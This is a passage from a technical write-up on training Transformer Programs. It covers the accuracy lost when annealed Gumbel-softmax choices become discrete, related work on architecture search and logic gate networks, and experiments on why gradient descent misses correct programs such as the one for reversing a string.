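Training makes a Transformer Program's blended choices discrete by annealing, which means gradually lowering the temperature. During annealing, a model that answers nearly every example correctly while its choices are still blended can become a discrete program that gets most of them wrong.

### The training recipe

Friedman and colleagues train their benchmark models with Adam for 250 epochs, or passes through the training data, with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 512 examples. They lower the temperature geometrically from 3.0 to 0.01, multiplying it by the same factor at every step. After t of T steps, it is

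τ(t) = 3.0 × (1/300)^(t/T)

A run has about 8,000 steps, so each step lowers the temperature by about 0.07%. The temperature reaches 1 at about epoch 48 and 0.1 at about epoch 149, so most draws are close to one-hot for roughly the last 100 epochs. A linear schedule would keep the temperature above 0.1 until epoch 242. Later work has also tried cyclic schedules and sparsemax, a variant of softmax that can give options a weight of exactly zero.

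The learning rate is high compared with the 0.0003 that Friedman and colleagues use for standard transformers on the same tasks. They say only that they chose the settings for Transformer Programs after initial experiments, but one likely reason for the high rate is that the scores have to change a lot. For one option out of eight to be drawn 99% of the time, its score has to exceed each of the others by about 6.5. Adam usually changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so the gap between two scores can grow by about 0.1 per step and needs at least 65 steps to reach 6.5. At a rate of 0.0003, it would need about 10,900 steps, more than the whole run.

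### From scores to code

After the last step, the extraction procedure takes the most likely set of discrete weights:

θ* = argmax over θ of p(θ | Φ)

A program's probability is a product over separate choices, so the most likely program combines the top-scoring option for each gate and each predicate row. Copying heads then attend to the highest-scoring position, and lookup-table layers return their top option, both without noise.

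The procedure ignores how close each choice was. A gate that favors one variable by 51% to 49% produces the same code as a gate that favors it by 99% to 1%. The most likely program can fail even when most randomly drawn programs work. Suppose two gates each independently read variable A with probability 0.6 and variable B with probability 0.4, and the program fails only if both read A. Random draws succeed 64% of the time, but in the extracted program both gates read A, so it always fails.

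The hard model and the extracted program should agree exactly, because the conversion only changes the notation. Friedman and colleagues' claim that the program is functionally identical to the transformer applies to the hard model. The soft model can give different answers, because its modules receive blends that never occur in the hard model or the program.

The hard model and the extracted Python code could still give different outputs because of small implementation differences, such as how they break ties or round the classifier's weights. Lee and colleagues' verifier works on a reconstruction of the hard model, so they accept a counterexample only after the code has also given the wrong answer.

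### Accuracy lost at a fixed checkpoint

Lee and colleagues measured how much extraction can reduce accuracy on the addition task. Their model had four layers, each with 24 heads and eight feed-forward layers. At epoch 71 of training, the soft model reached a sequence accuracy of 90.50%. A program extracted from the same saved weights got all the answer digits right in only 14.16% of 5,000 examples.

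The soft model's answer is scored as correct only if both the digits and the filler symbols after them are right, while the program needs only the right digits. This difference can't explain the drop in accuracy, because the program is scored more leniently.

The timing probably matters more. If the run used the default temperature range over its full 500 epochs, the temperature at epoch 71 was still about 1.3. Extraction at that point replaces many substantial blends with single options at once, and the rest of the model cannot adjust.

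### Accuracy lost as the temperature falls

Continued training gives the model that chance, but can also reduce accuracy. The same addition run ended at 56.12% after 500 epochs, about four times the score of the program from epoch 71 but 34.38 points below the soft model's peak.

Lee and colleagues saw a similar decline on double histogram. They trained five seeds for 300 epochs on data with a wider mix of counts, using models with four layers, 16 heads per layer and eight feed-forward layers per layer. All five soft models reached a sequence accuracy above 99.89% at some point, but the final programs differed widely:

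| Seed | Final sequence accuracy |
|---|---|
| 13877 | 32.01% |
| 27983 | 92.10% |
| 47389 | 77.28% |
| 51229 | 96.90% |
| 56543 | 100.00% |

Overfitting is unlikely because the training and test examples came from the same generator and could overlap. The falling temperature is a more plausible cause, but confirming this would require a comparison run that holds the temperature constant after the soft model's peak.

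### How a useful blend disappears

Lee and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to a change in what modules pass to each other. If a head averages several variables, later computations adapt to the average and may stop working once the head reads a single variable.

A small addition task shows how this can happen. Suppose each digit is 0 or 1, and earlier heads have copied both digits to the same position. A later head attends to that position, and its value gate gives each digit a weight of 0.5. The head's output block has one coordinate for the value 0 and one for the value 1, so the digits 0 and 1 produce (0.5, 0.5).

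The classifier can turn this blend into the correct sum with the following weights:

| Value in the block | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

For the block (0.5, 0.5), the three answers score 0, 1 and 0, so the classifier correctly returns 1. Now suppose the gate's scores very slightly favor the first digit. The hard model then reads only that digit:

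| Digits | Soft block | Soft answer | Hard block | Hard answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0 + 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 + 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| 1 + 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 2 |

The soft model is right in all four cases, and the hard model is right in two. The hard model never returns 1, because only a blend gives 1 the highest score.

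The blend also breaks down gradually if training continues. With these classifier weights, the model adds two different digits correctly only if the gate gives each of them a weight between 0.25 and 0.75. Gumbel noise changes the weights from draw to draw. If the gate's two scores stay equal, the share of draws within this range is (3^τ − 1)/(3^τ + 1). On the 250-epoch schedule, this gives:

| Epoch | Temperature | Draws in which the blend works | Accuracy over the four sums |
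|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 93% | 96% |
| 48 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 149 | 0.1 | 5% | 53% |
| 250 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 50% |

The learned weights are the same in every row, so the falling temperature alone causes the decline. In a real run, gradient descent would keep adjusting the weights and might reach a discrete solution, such as a lookup table that reads one digit with each gate. But the two gates, the table and the classifier would all have to change together. At low temperatures, options whose scores are not close to the highest receive almost no gradient, so a run that hasn't reached the table solution by then may never reach it. This could explain why some double histogram seeds kept their accuracy and others lost it, although Lee and colleagues do not identify the blends involved.

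### Which checkpoint to keep

Friedman and colleagues save their standard transformers at several points during training and keep the version with the best validation score, a common practice in machine learning. Choosing a Transformer Program checkpoint by its soft score would be a mistake, because that score includes any gains from blends that the extracted program can't use. For named entity recognition, they discretize the program at the end of training and then report its results.

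The soft peak also does not reliably predict which seed will do best. In the addition study, the seed with the best final score, 69.60%, did not have the highest soft peak. On double histogram, the five seeds' soft peaks were within 0.11 points of each other, yet one seed ended at 32% and another at 100%.

Lee and colleagues use the final checkpoint of an annealed run as their standard. One could instead test the hard model on validation data throughout training and keep the checkpoint where it does best. This requires only an extra evaluation without noise, and it tests the same computation that the extracted program will carry out. The 57.60% sequence accuracy that Lee and colleagues report for the most-frequent task after improving the training data comes from a soft model, so the extracted program may score higher or lower.

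### The same gap in architecture search

Researchers encountered this problem earlier in differentiable architecture search, which uses gradient descent to choose the parts of a neural network. During the search, each connection in a "supernet" computes a weighted mixture of candidate operations. The final network keeps only the operation with the largest weight at each connection.

The largest weight may be a weak basis for choosing an operation. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) cites a connection with eight candidate operations, where the top three had weights of 0.176, 0.174 and 0.170. The top operation supplied less than a fifth of the mixture, so such a supernet can perform very differently from the discrete network derived from it.

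One remedy is to penalize spreading weight across many options during the search. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020) adds an entropy-based penalty to the loss. Entropy is high when the weights are evenly spread and zero when one option has all the weight. The penalty made the drop in accuracy much smaller. In *The devil is in discretization discrepancy* (2024), a supernet with a strong entropy penalty could lose 30% of its connections without a noticeable fall in performance.

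An entropy penalty pushes the scores themselves apart, which a lower temperature does not do, so the same option wins more often. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether that option is the right one, and applying it too early may settle a choice before the rest of the network is useful.

### Logic gate networks

Differentiable logic gate networks are a closer parallel, because they also consist of discrete operations once trained. Each neuron takes two inputs and is trained to apply one of the 16 possible Boolean functions, such as AND or OR. In the standard version, the neuron outputs a softmax-weighted mixture of all 16 functions during training and afterwards keeps only the function with the largest weight.

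Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied 12-layer networks of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard version, 49.81% of the trained neurons were still about as undecided between functions as untrained ones, and deeper networks had a larger gap between soft and discrete accuracy. The researchers added Gumbel noise and used a straight-through estimator, so that each neuron applied a single function in the forward calculation. This reduced the gap by 98% and left no undecided neurons by the same measure.

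Transformer Programs already use the noise in training. When Yousefi and colleagues tested noise without the hard forward calculation, training was slightly faster, but the gap was larger than when they used both. Noise also did not prevent a large loss of accuracy on addition. The hard forward calculation is therefore the more promising idea to borrow.

Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, separates the effect of hard choices from that of noise. With hard choices and no noise, the network makes the same selections during training as in its final form, so selection causes no accuracy gap between the two. With noise added, the gap is close to zero when training succeeds. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) also applies hard choices to a neuron's input connections, which play much the same role as read gates. *On the Depth Scalability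 of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) uses hard choices for both inputs and operations, so the network already runs as the final circuit during training.

In the two-digit example, a hard gate would give the classifier one digit at a time, never a blend. The classifier could then get at most half of the sums right, so the loss would stay high until the model learned to use both digits. This would prevent the misleading early success, but it wouldn't make the correct solution easier to find.

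A straight-through version would also need a different temperature schedule. Its forward choice is hard at any temperature, so it doesn't need annealing to become discrete. The temperature still controls how widely the gradient spreads over the options, and low values can reduce accuracy. Kim found that accuracy collapsed at low temperatures when training combined hard choices with noise. Yousefi and colleagues saw a smaller drop, with a best accuracy of 54.7% at a fixed temperature of 0.01, compared with 56.6% to 57.8% at temperatures between 0.05 and 1. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses two temperatures for logic gate networks, a low one that makes the forward choice nearly deterministic and a high one that lets gradients reach many options.

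A network can fail when its choices become fully discrete, even if they already look settled. Gerlach (2026) proves this with a simple construction in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 100 neurons, and the correct total is 5. If every neuron gives a weight of 5% to "output 1" and 95% to "output 0", the soft total is exactly 5. Taking the top option for each neuron makes every output 0, so the total becomes 0. The same failure occurs with 1,000 neurons and a weight of 0.5% each, although every choice looks even more certain.

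Gumbel noise offers some protection against this failure. At a low temperature, each of the 100 neurons would output a value close to 0 or 1 in each draw, and only 18% of draws would contain exactly five 1s. The problem would therefore show up in the training loss, which it doesn't with a noise-free mixture.

Gerlach also compared ways of making the choices permanent. One was to fix all the gates at their top options well before the end and then continue training:

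| Network | Gates fixed after training | Gates fixed during training |
|---|---|---|
| Compact-S | 64.63% | 66.41% |
| Compact-M | 67.67% | 69.26% |
| TreeLogicNet-S | 59.29% | 60.50% |

These are the discrete networks' accuracies on CIFAR-10. A more elaborate method, which fixes each gate once its estimated effect on the loss is favorable, gave similar results. Gerlach concludes that the chance to adapt to discrete computation matters more than the exact order in which the gates become fixed.

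A Transformer Program could use the same approach by fixing its gates and predicate rows early, then training the classifier and the networks inside its lookup-table layers on the hard outputs. Similarly, architecture search often retrains the chosen network after the search. Retraining would help when the later parts are merely tuned to the wrong inputs, but it can't restore information that the fixed choices have discarded. If the gate in the two-digit example selects the first digit and nothing else reads the second, retraining can't raise the accuracy above 50%.

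## Attempts to improve the search

Researchers have tried to make these models easier to train by changing the relaxation, the attention heads, the temperature schedule and the architecture. In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) argue that training with Gumbel-softmax often gets stuck in poor local optima and does too little to make choices sparse. They use a new relaxation and two new kinds of attention, and keep the original temperature schedule.

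### Sparsemax

A softmax never gives an option a weight of exactly zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement that can. Sparsemax treats a list of scores z as a point in space and returns the nearest point p whose coordinates are valid weights:

sparsemax(z) = argmin over p of ‖p − z‖², where every pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = 1

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero. To compute the threshold, it sorts the scores from highest to lowest and finds the largest k for which 1 + k × (the k-th score) is greater than the sum of the top k scores. It then subtracts 1 from that sum and divides the result by k.

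The earlier example had noisy sums of 1.2, 1.6 and −0.3. At a temperature of 1, the test succeeds for two options, because 1 + 2 × 1.2 = 3.4 is greater than 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8. It fails for three, because 1 + 3 × (−0.3) = 0.1 is less than 2.5. The threshold is therefore (2.8 − 1)/2 = 0.9, and the weights are 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Dividing the sums by other temperatures first gives:

| Temperature | Softmax | Sparsemax |
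|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.22 | 0.43, 0.57, 0 |
| 1 | 0.37, 0.55, 0.08 | 0.30, 0.70, 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02, 0.98, 0.00 | 0, 1, 0 |

Sparsemax becomes exactly one-hot as soon as the temperature is no higher than the gap between the top two sums, which is 0.4 here.

The gradient is sparse too. An option with zero weight receives no gradient, and when one option has all the weight, no score receives any. In this draw, the third option gets no correction even at a temperature of 3, where the softmax still gave it a useful one. A different draw of the noise may give it a nonzero weight, and so a gradient.

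The gate with two equally scored options and losses of 1 and 2 shows how this affects training. The exact derivative was −0.25. With the same Gumbel noise, the two relaxations give these estimates:

| Temperature | Softmax: average (standard deviation) | Sparsemax: average (standard deviation) | Sparsemax draws with no gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.08 (0.01) | −0.15 (0.05) | 9% |
| 1 | −0.17 (0.07) | −0.23 (0.25) | 54% |
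| 0.1 | −0.25 (0.6) | −0.25 (1.1) | 95% |
| 0.01 | −0.25 (2.0) | −0.25 (3.5) | 99.5% |

In this example, sparsemax has less bias at high temperatures but more variance at every temperature. Late in training, it no longer has less bias but still has more variance.

### Moving from one relaxation to the other

Lai-Dang and colleagues compute both sets of weights from the same noisy scores and mix them:

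y = (1 − α) × y_soft + α × y_sparse, with α = (τ₁ − τ)/(τ₁ − τ₂)

The blend weight α is 0 when the temperature τ equals τ₁ and rises to 1 as τ falls to τ₂. Training therefore starts with Gumbel-softmax, to explore many options, and ends with what the paper calls Gumbel-sparsemax, to settle on a few.

If τ₁ and τ₂ are the start and end temperatures of the usual schedule, 3.0 and 0.01, most of the change in the blend weight α happens early. It passes one half at about epoch 30 of 250 and reaches 0.67 at epoch 48, when the temperature is 1. The three-option example then has weights of 0.32, 0.65 and 0.03. By the time α is close to 1, the softmax weights are usually almost one-hot. An appendix to the paper also sets α to 1 above τ₁ and to 0 below τ₂, the reverse of what the formula implies. This discrepancy matters if the transition covers only part of the temperature range, and anyone reimplementing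 the method has to choose which version to follow.

Sparsemax, like a lower temperature, changes how the options are blended but not how often each one ranks first, because it preserves the order of the noisy scores. In the two-digit addition example, where the classifier needed a nearly even mixture of both digits, a gate with equal scores would supply a usable mixture in 50% of softmax draws at a temperature of 1 but in only 24% of sparsemax draws. Sparsemax could therefore make a model less likely to rely on mixtures that extraction will remove.

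### New attention heads and what they leave discrete

The second change, uncertainty-aware attention, gives each categorical head two attention patterns. One comes from the usual predicate matrix, and the other from real-valued scores like those in RASP's `select_best`. The head mixes them:

A = g × A_cat + (1 − g) × A_score

A small neural network calculates the gate g, a number between 0 and 1, from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the categorical pattern and a reference pattern. This divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. A high divergence is meant to indicate uncertainty and shift the head toward the scores.

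This signal is hard to interpret because the reference changes during training. The reference starts as an even spread over all positions and moves toward a one-hot version of the categorical pattern as the temperature falls. With eight positions, a perfectly definite pattern has a divergence of 0.50 from the reference at the start of training, and an even pattern has a divergence of 0. By the end, the two values have roughly swapped. A low divergence therefore indicates an even pattern early in training and a definite one late in training, so the gate's network has to keep adjusting.

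The predicate matrix is still discrete after training, but the gate and the scores are real numbers. If g ends at 0.8 and the two patterns point to different positions, the head copies 80% of one value and 20% of another, which no line of a Transformer Program can express. Lai-Dang and colleagues say extraction works much as before, and the code they print contains only ordinary predicates and calls to `select_closest`. They do not explain how they convert a mixture of two patterns into one of these calls, so it is unclear whether their programs match the trained networks exactly.

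The third change, position-aware attention, adds learned and fixed position encodings to the numbers that a counting head sums. If these encodings add 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the variable `ones` at the first four positions, a head that matches b's would return 1.2 + 1.3 = 2.5 for "abbc" and 1.3 + 1.4 = 2.7 for "acbb". The result depends on where the matches are, which could help with ties in the most-frequent task.

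The matching rule stays discrete here too, but the outputs are no longer whole numbers. With eight positions, an ordinary first-layer count has nine possible values, while a sum that uses position encodings can have up to 2⁸ = 256, because each set of matching positions can give a different sum. With sixteen positions the maximum is 65,536, and a lookup table that takes two such sums as input could have billions of entries. Friedman and colleagues had left learned numerical inputs out of their models partly to avoid such large tables.

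### Shorter programs

Lai-Dang and colleagues trained models for the most-frequent task with every combination of the three changes:

| New relaxation | Uncertainty-aware attention | Position-aware attention | Accuracy | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 76.44% | 1,334 |
| yes | – | – | 73.61% | 920 |
| – | yes | – | 77.34% | 896 |
| – | – | yes | 76.26% | 1,028 |
| yes | yes | – | 78.25% | 850 |
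| yes | – | yes | 75.01% | 939 |
| – | yes | yes | 78.62% | 938 |
| yes | yes | yes | 80.80% | 894 |

By itself, the new relaxation shortened the program by 31% and lowered accuracy by 2.83 points. Adding it to the other combinations changed accuracy by −1.25, +0.91 and +2.18 points. Over all four comparisons, its average effect on accuracy was close to zero, but it shortened the program every time. Uncertainty-aware attention raised accuracy in all four of its comparisons, by 0.90 to 5.79 points, so it is the likelier source of the improvement.

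These are single figures with no reported spread across seeds, so differences of one or two points could be chance. The paper also states that using sparsemax throughout training lowered accuracy, but the ablation it cites does not include such a run.

"Lines" here means active rules. The count includes each branch of a predicate, each call that selects positions or aggregates values, and the steps that look up classifier weights. It has no separate entry for the gates that mix the two attention patterns. Friedman and colleagues and Lee and colleagues report the length of a Python file instead, so their counts are not comparable with these.

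A lower count does not necessarily mean clearer logic. One head in the original method's double histogram program pairs the eight positions with seven different key positions, so it needs seven branches. The corresponding head in the new program needs only four, because it pairs positions 0, 3 and 4 with position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 with position 6. The second rule is shorter, but a reader would find its purpose just as hard to identify.

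On the other tasks, the full method mostly kept accuracy about the same. For classifying questions by topic, it cut the program from 5,520 lines to 827, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%. For separating subjective from objective sentences, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.4%. The large gain was on double histogram, where accuracy rose from 66.78% to 91.81%, although Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% without any of the changes.

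A further comparison appears to show that uncertainty-aware attention produced that gain, with 66.78% for categorical attention, 79.68% for score-based attention and 91.81% for the mixture of the two. But the mixture's accuracies and line counts match those of the full method on every task. For most-frequent, the comparison lists 80.80% and 894 lines, whereas the ablation lists 77.34% and 896 lines for uncertainty-aware attention alone. So it remains unknown how much each change contributed to the double histogram result.

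### Independent tests

Lee and colleagues wrote their own implementation of all three changes and tested it on the most-frequent task, with four layers, 16 heads per layer and two feed-forward layers per layer. They also tried a cyclic schedule, which ran through three temperature cycles and started from 2 instead of 3. These are token accuracies over five seeds:

| Recipe | Lowest seed | Highest seed | Average |
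|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recipe | 80.90% | 82.40% | 81.78% |
| Adaptive Transformer Programs | 60.13% | 68.91% | 64.98% |
| Cyclic temperature | 47.63% | 59.33% | 55.38% |

Every run with either modification did worse than every run with the plain recipe. The plain recipe's average was slightly above the 80.80% that Lai-Dang and colleagues reported for their full method, though on a larger model and different data.

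The failure is hard to trace to one cause because the test changed the relaxation, both kinds of attention and the embeddings together. The models were also larger than those in the original study, which had two or three layers of four or eight heads. A new implementation may also differ from the original in details the paper doesn't specify, such as the direction of the blend weight outside the transition range.

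The cyclic result is also hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues did not separate the effect of the schedule from differences in the data. Data alone can make a large difference on this task. When they requested 50,000 training examples instead of 20,000 and kept the plain recipe, the average fell to 69.16%. The cyclic average is lower still, so the result does not support cyclic schedules, but the data may account for part of the 26-point deficit. Cyclic schedules would probably cause some difficulty anyway, because raising the temperature again turns nearly settled choices back into blends, and the modules above must then readapt to inputs that the final program will never produce.

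On addition, Lee and colleagues tested an entropy penalty of the kind used in architecture search. The models had three layers, 16 heads per layer and eight feed-forward layers per layer:

| Seed | Plain recipe | Entropy penalty and longer training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13877 | 90.23% | 91.79% | +1.56 |
| 27983 | 92.76% | 96.98% | +4.22 |
| 47389 | 89.48% | 93.32% | +3.84 |
| 51229 | 94.22% | 92.71% | −1.51 |
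| 56543 | 91.36% | 90.34% | −1.02 |
| Average | 91.61% | 93.03% | +1.42 |

Three seeds improved and two got worse. The modified runs also trained for 500 epochs instead of 250 and were set to use more data, so the small average gain may not be due to the penalty. Lee and colleagues also tried position coupling, which gives the same position number to related digits, such as those with the same place value. It averaged 90.87%, slightly below the plain recipe.

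Longer training is a plausible remedy because it lowers the temperature more slowly. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) tests the effect of annealing speed in a different model that also learns discrete programs through Gumbel-softmax. Every run had 100,000 training steps, and only the number of steps spent lowering the temperature varied. Annealing over 1,000 steps gave an accuracy of 0, and 5,000 steps gave 0.41. With 10,000 steps or more, all runs reached 1.00. Slower annealing evidently doesn't prevent every loss in a Transformer Program, since the addition model that lost much of its soft accuracy had also trained for 500 epochs.

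### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang and colleagues changed the architecture so that fewer parts have to become discrete. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable in the residual stream is a single number, and modules still select their inputs with read gates. During training, the model samples these gates with the mixture of Gumbel-softmax and Gumbel-sparsemax from Lai-Dang and colleagues. The mixing weight goes from 0 at the initial temperature to 1 at the final temperature.

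An attention head reads one number as its query and one as its key, and turns each into a vector by interpolating between learned vectors for fixed points on the number line. It takes the dot product of these vectors, adds a learned bias that depends on the distance between the two positions, and samples one position with the same mixed relaxation. Once the choice has hardened, the head is a pointer that copies one number unchanged. Tiny feed-forward networks do the arithmetic, usually reading two numbers and writing one, and a linear output layer adds up the results.

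The matching rule therefore stays continuous, as do the small networks, and extraction has to recover both from their behavior. Zhang and colleagues test whether each head usually copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each small network, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the recorded inputs and outputs. They then drop variables with negligible weights in the output layer and trace the remaining ones back to the input.

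One of the programs computes whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With a for the current bit and b for the preceding one, symbolic regression gave the small network's output as

v = 3.57 × (b − 0.41) × (a − 0.41) − 0.61

and the output layer returns −0.56v + 0.17a + 0.17b, after combining two heads that both fetch b. Multiplying this out gives approximately a + b − 2ab, which is 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. The logic is easy to see after the algebra, but hardly visible in the extracted code.

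The code comes from fitted formulas and statistical tests, so it approximates the trained network, usually very well, whereas a Transformer Program reproduces its hard model exactly. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20. On the other four, accuracy was 0.99 for adding binary numbers, 0.98 for checking brackets, 0.67 for dividing a binary number by three and 0.02 for simulating motion in a magnetic field. MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent neural networks, solved 21 of the same tasks but could not handle five others with continuous values, on which the Discrete Transformer had small errors. The benchmark favors the Discrete Transformer because Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognizing palindromes.

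### Solving the task before choosing the structure

Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 10 to 0.1 over 50 epochs and tracked the soft loss, the discretization discrepancy, and structural agreement. The discretization discrepancy is the loss with every choice set to its top option, minus the soft loss. Structural agreement is the share of read gates whose top option already matches their top option at the end of training.

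The soft loss fell first. The discrepancy dropped noticeably later, at about the time structural agreement approached 1, and the delay was clearest on harder tasks such as simulating a spring. The network had therefore learned to give good answers while some gates still favored variables other than their final ones. Annealing changed part of the structure as well as sharpening choices that training had already made.

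Lee and colleagues' addition and double histogram models also performed best while their choices were still soft. But in the Discrete Transformer, the discrepancy closed and the loss stayed low. One difference is the size of the search. The model for the two-bit task has one layer with two heads and two small networks. Its heads can read only the input, and each network chooses two inputs from three variables, so the gates have 3⁴ = 81 possible settings. The continuous parts can also adapt to whichever setting is chosen, since the small networks and the output layer can finish the calculation with nearly any setting that supplies both bits. Training a larger Transformer Program also involves choosing thousands of predicate rows, and a wrong row can remove information that later modules need.

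### Model size and annealing speed

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the architecture matters by varying the number of layers, heads and small networks on three tasks, with three seeds each. Adding the last two numbers needed an attention head, the two-bit task needed a head and a small network, and the spring task needed two heads. All three seeds succeeded in every larger model they list.

Extra capacity mainly made the programs longer, because several heads learned to fetch the same number. The program for adding the last two numbers grew from 22 lines in a minimal model to 123 lines in one with four layers of eight heads and eight small networks. An L1 penalty, which pushes the output layer's weights toward zero, removed much of this duplication. In models with four layers of four heads and four small networks, it shortened the three programs from 78, 85 and 96 lines to 22, 42 and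 34, and they remained accurate.

Large models also benefited from slower annealing. On the spring task, the same four-layer model had a final training loss of 0.0037 when the temperature fell over 25 epochs, 0.0000024 over 50 epochs and 0.0000004 over 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training takes time to determine which of the redundant modules will perform the computation. Longer annealing may also have helped by giving the model more training.

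### Steering the search by removing options

The architecture can also determine which of several correct programs training produces. To find the larger of two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally uses a small network to compute b + max(0, a − b). When Zhang and colleagues removed the small networks, an attention head learned to pick the larger number directly.

In the spring task, the usual program calculates each new value y from the two before it and an input x:

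yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

Zhang and colleagues then hid the two most recent values of y from the model. The model learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁, which is the same rule with yₜ₋₁ replaced by its own formula. Removing an option can thus direct training to another solution without changing the relaxation, if someone knows which option to remove.

Limiting how many numbers each small network reads can also keep training from finding a solution that the model could represent. With two inputs per network, a model with two layers, two heads and two small networks per layer solved several tasks that depend on pairs of values. It failed on the parity of the last three bits, with an error of 0.469, barely better than answering 0.5 every time. In a correct program for this model, the two heads could fetch the two earlier bits, a first-layer network could compare two of the three bits, and a second-layer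 network could compare the result with the remaining bit. Training found a solution only when Zhang and colleagues let each network read three or more numbers, so that a single network could do the whole calculation.

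## Programs the model can express but training does not find

A Transformer Program can give wrong answers either because no correct program satisfies its constraints or because training didn't find one that does. Friedman and colleagues consider the second problem the main one. For many of the benchmark tasks, a person can write a perfect program within the constraints, but gradient descent doesn't find it.

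The problem grows with the size of the task. At the usual limits of eight symbols and eight positions, the best reverse model was almost perfect. When Friedman and colleagues raised both limits to 16, standard transformers got worse, but Transformer Programs declined much more and trailed them by more than 50 points in the hardest setting. The correct program for reverse is the same at both sizes, but the larger size allows many more wrong ones, because going from cardinality 8 to 16 raises the number of possible predicate matrices from about 17 million to 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

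### A short program for reverse

Friedman and colleagues studied reverse at the larger size because its solution, adapted from Weiss and colleagues, is so short. It needs two layers with one copying head each and a lookup table between them. With `END` for the symbol that closes each string, the program is equivalent to:

```python
def find_end(query, key):
    return key == END

def same(query, key):
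    return key == query

length = aggregate(select_closest(tokens, tokens, find_end), positions)
target = [n - i for n, i in zip(length, positions)]
output = aggregate(select_closest(positions, target, same), tokens)
```

The first head finds the end symbol and copies its position to every other position. The table subtracts each position from this number, which gives the position of the letter that belongs there. The second head fetches that letter. For "abcd", with the start symbol at position 0 and the end symbol at position 5, the steps are:

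| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | d |
| First head's output | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Table's output | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second head's output | d | c | b | a |

Each query value matches a single key value and the table reads two variables, so the program satisfies every constraint. It also works for strings of any length the variables can represent.

### Setting parts of the program by hand

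To find out which parts training fails to learn, Friedman and colleagues gave a two-layer model some of the solution. They initialized the scores of the chosen read gates and predicate matrices to encode the program above, initialized everything else at random, and trained the model for 100 epochs. The weights inside the feed-forward layer and the classifier always started at random. The paper doesn't mention freezing the hand-set scores, so training may have been able to change them.

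The table gives the token accuracy of the resulting programs in three runs per condition:

| Gates and predicates left random | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 23.2% | 23.6% | 24.1% | 23.6% |
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 80.8% | 93.5% |
| First head's gates | 35.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| First head's predicate | 99.1% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 87.1% |
| Feed-forward gates | 95.1% | 94.1% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
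| Second head's gates | 17.1% | 13.7% | 20.2% | 17.0% |
| Second head's predicate | 37.9% | 40.3% | 18.5% | 32.2% |

Without help, the model gets fewer than a quarter of the tokens right. With all the gates and predicates set correctly, two of the three runs are almost perfect and the third ends at 80.8%. The model can therefore express the solution, and the training data are good enough to learn the subtraction and the classifier, but setting all the gates and predicates correctly doesn't guarantee success.

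Friedman and colleagues write that the model fails if any one component of either attention layer starts at random. Their results support this for three of the four attention components. The exception is the first head's predicate, where one run reached 99.1% and the other two were close to the weakest run in which no component started at random. With three runs per condition, the difference between averages of 87.1% and 93.5% could easily be due to chance.

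All three models that started with every gate and rule correct except the second head's gates did worse than the models that started with nothing correct. The second head can read four variables (the token, the position, the first head's output and the table's output), so its three gates have 4³ = 64 possible settings. In one of the two settings that work, the query gate reads the table's output and the key gate reads the position. The other swaps these two, which makes no difference because reversing a string twice restores it.

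Gradient descent failed to find the right setting all three times, but someone who knew the rest of the program could find it by training one model for each of the 64 settings. This would take at most about 16 hours on one graphics card, since the benchmark models took 5 to 15 minutes each.

The temperature in the case study fell over 100 epochs instead of 250, so the choices hardened 2.5 times as fast. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with slower annealing. The experiment also covers only one task and a small model that needs every head, whereas a wider model has several chances to learn each step.

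### Why attention may be harder to learn

Friedman and colleagues suggest that attention layers may be more likely to get stuck in local minima, settings that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. This is a conjecture, since they did not examine the loss around the settings where training ended. But the experiment does rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that attention has more options to choose from.

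The feed-forward layer's two gates each read one of three variables, which gives nine settings. Two of these work, because the layer can learn to subtract with the length and position in either order. The first head's three gates each read one of two variables, which gives eight settings. Two of these also work, because every row of the head's predicate points to the end symbol, so the query gate can read either variable. A random setting is about as likely to work in the feed-forward layer (2/9) as in the first head (2/8), but accuracy averaged 94.8% with random feed-forward gates and 40.5% with random gates in the first head.

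The difference may lie in how the choices depend on one another. With the predicate set correctly, the first head's key and value gates have four combinations:

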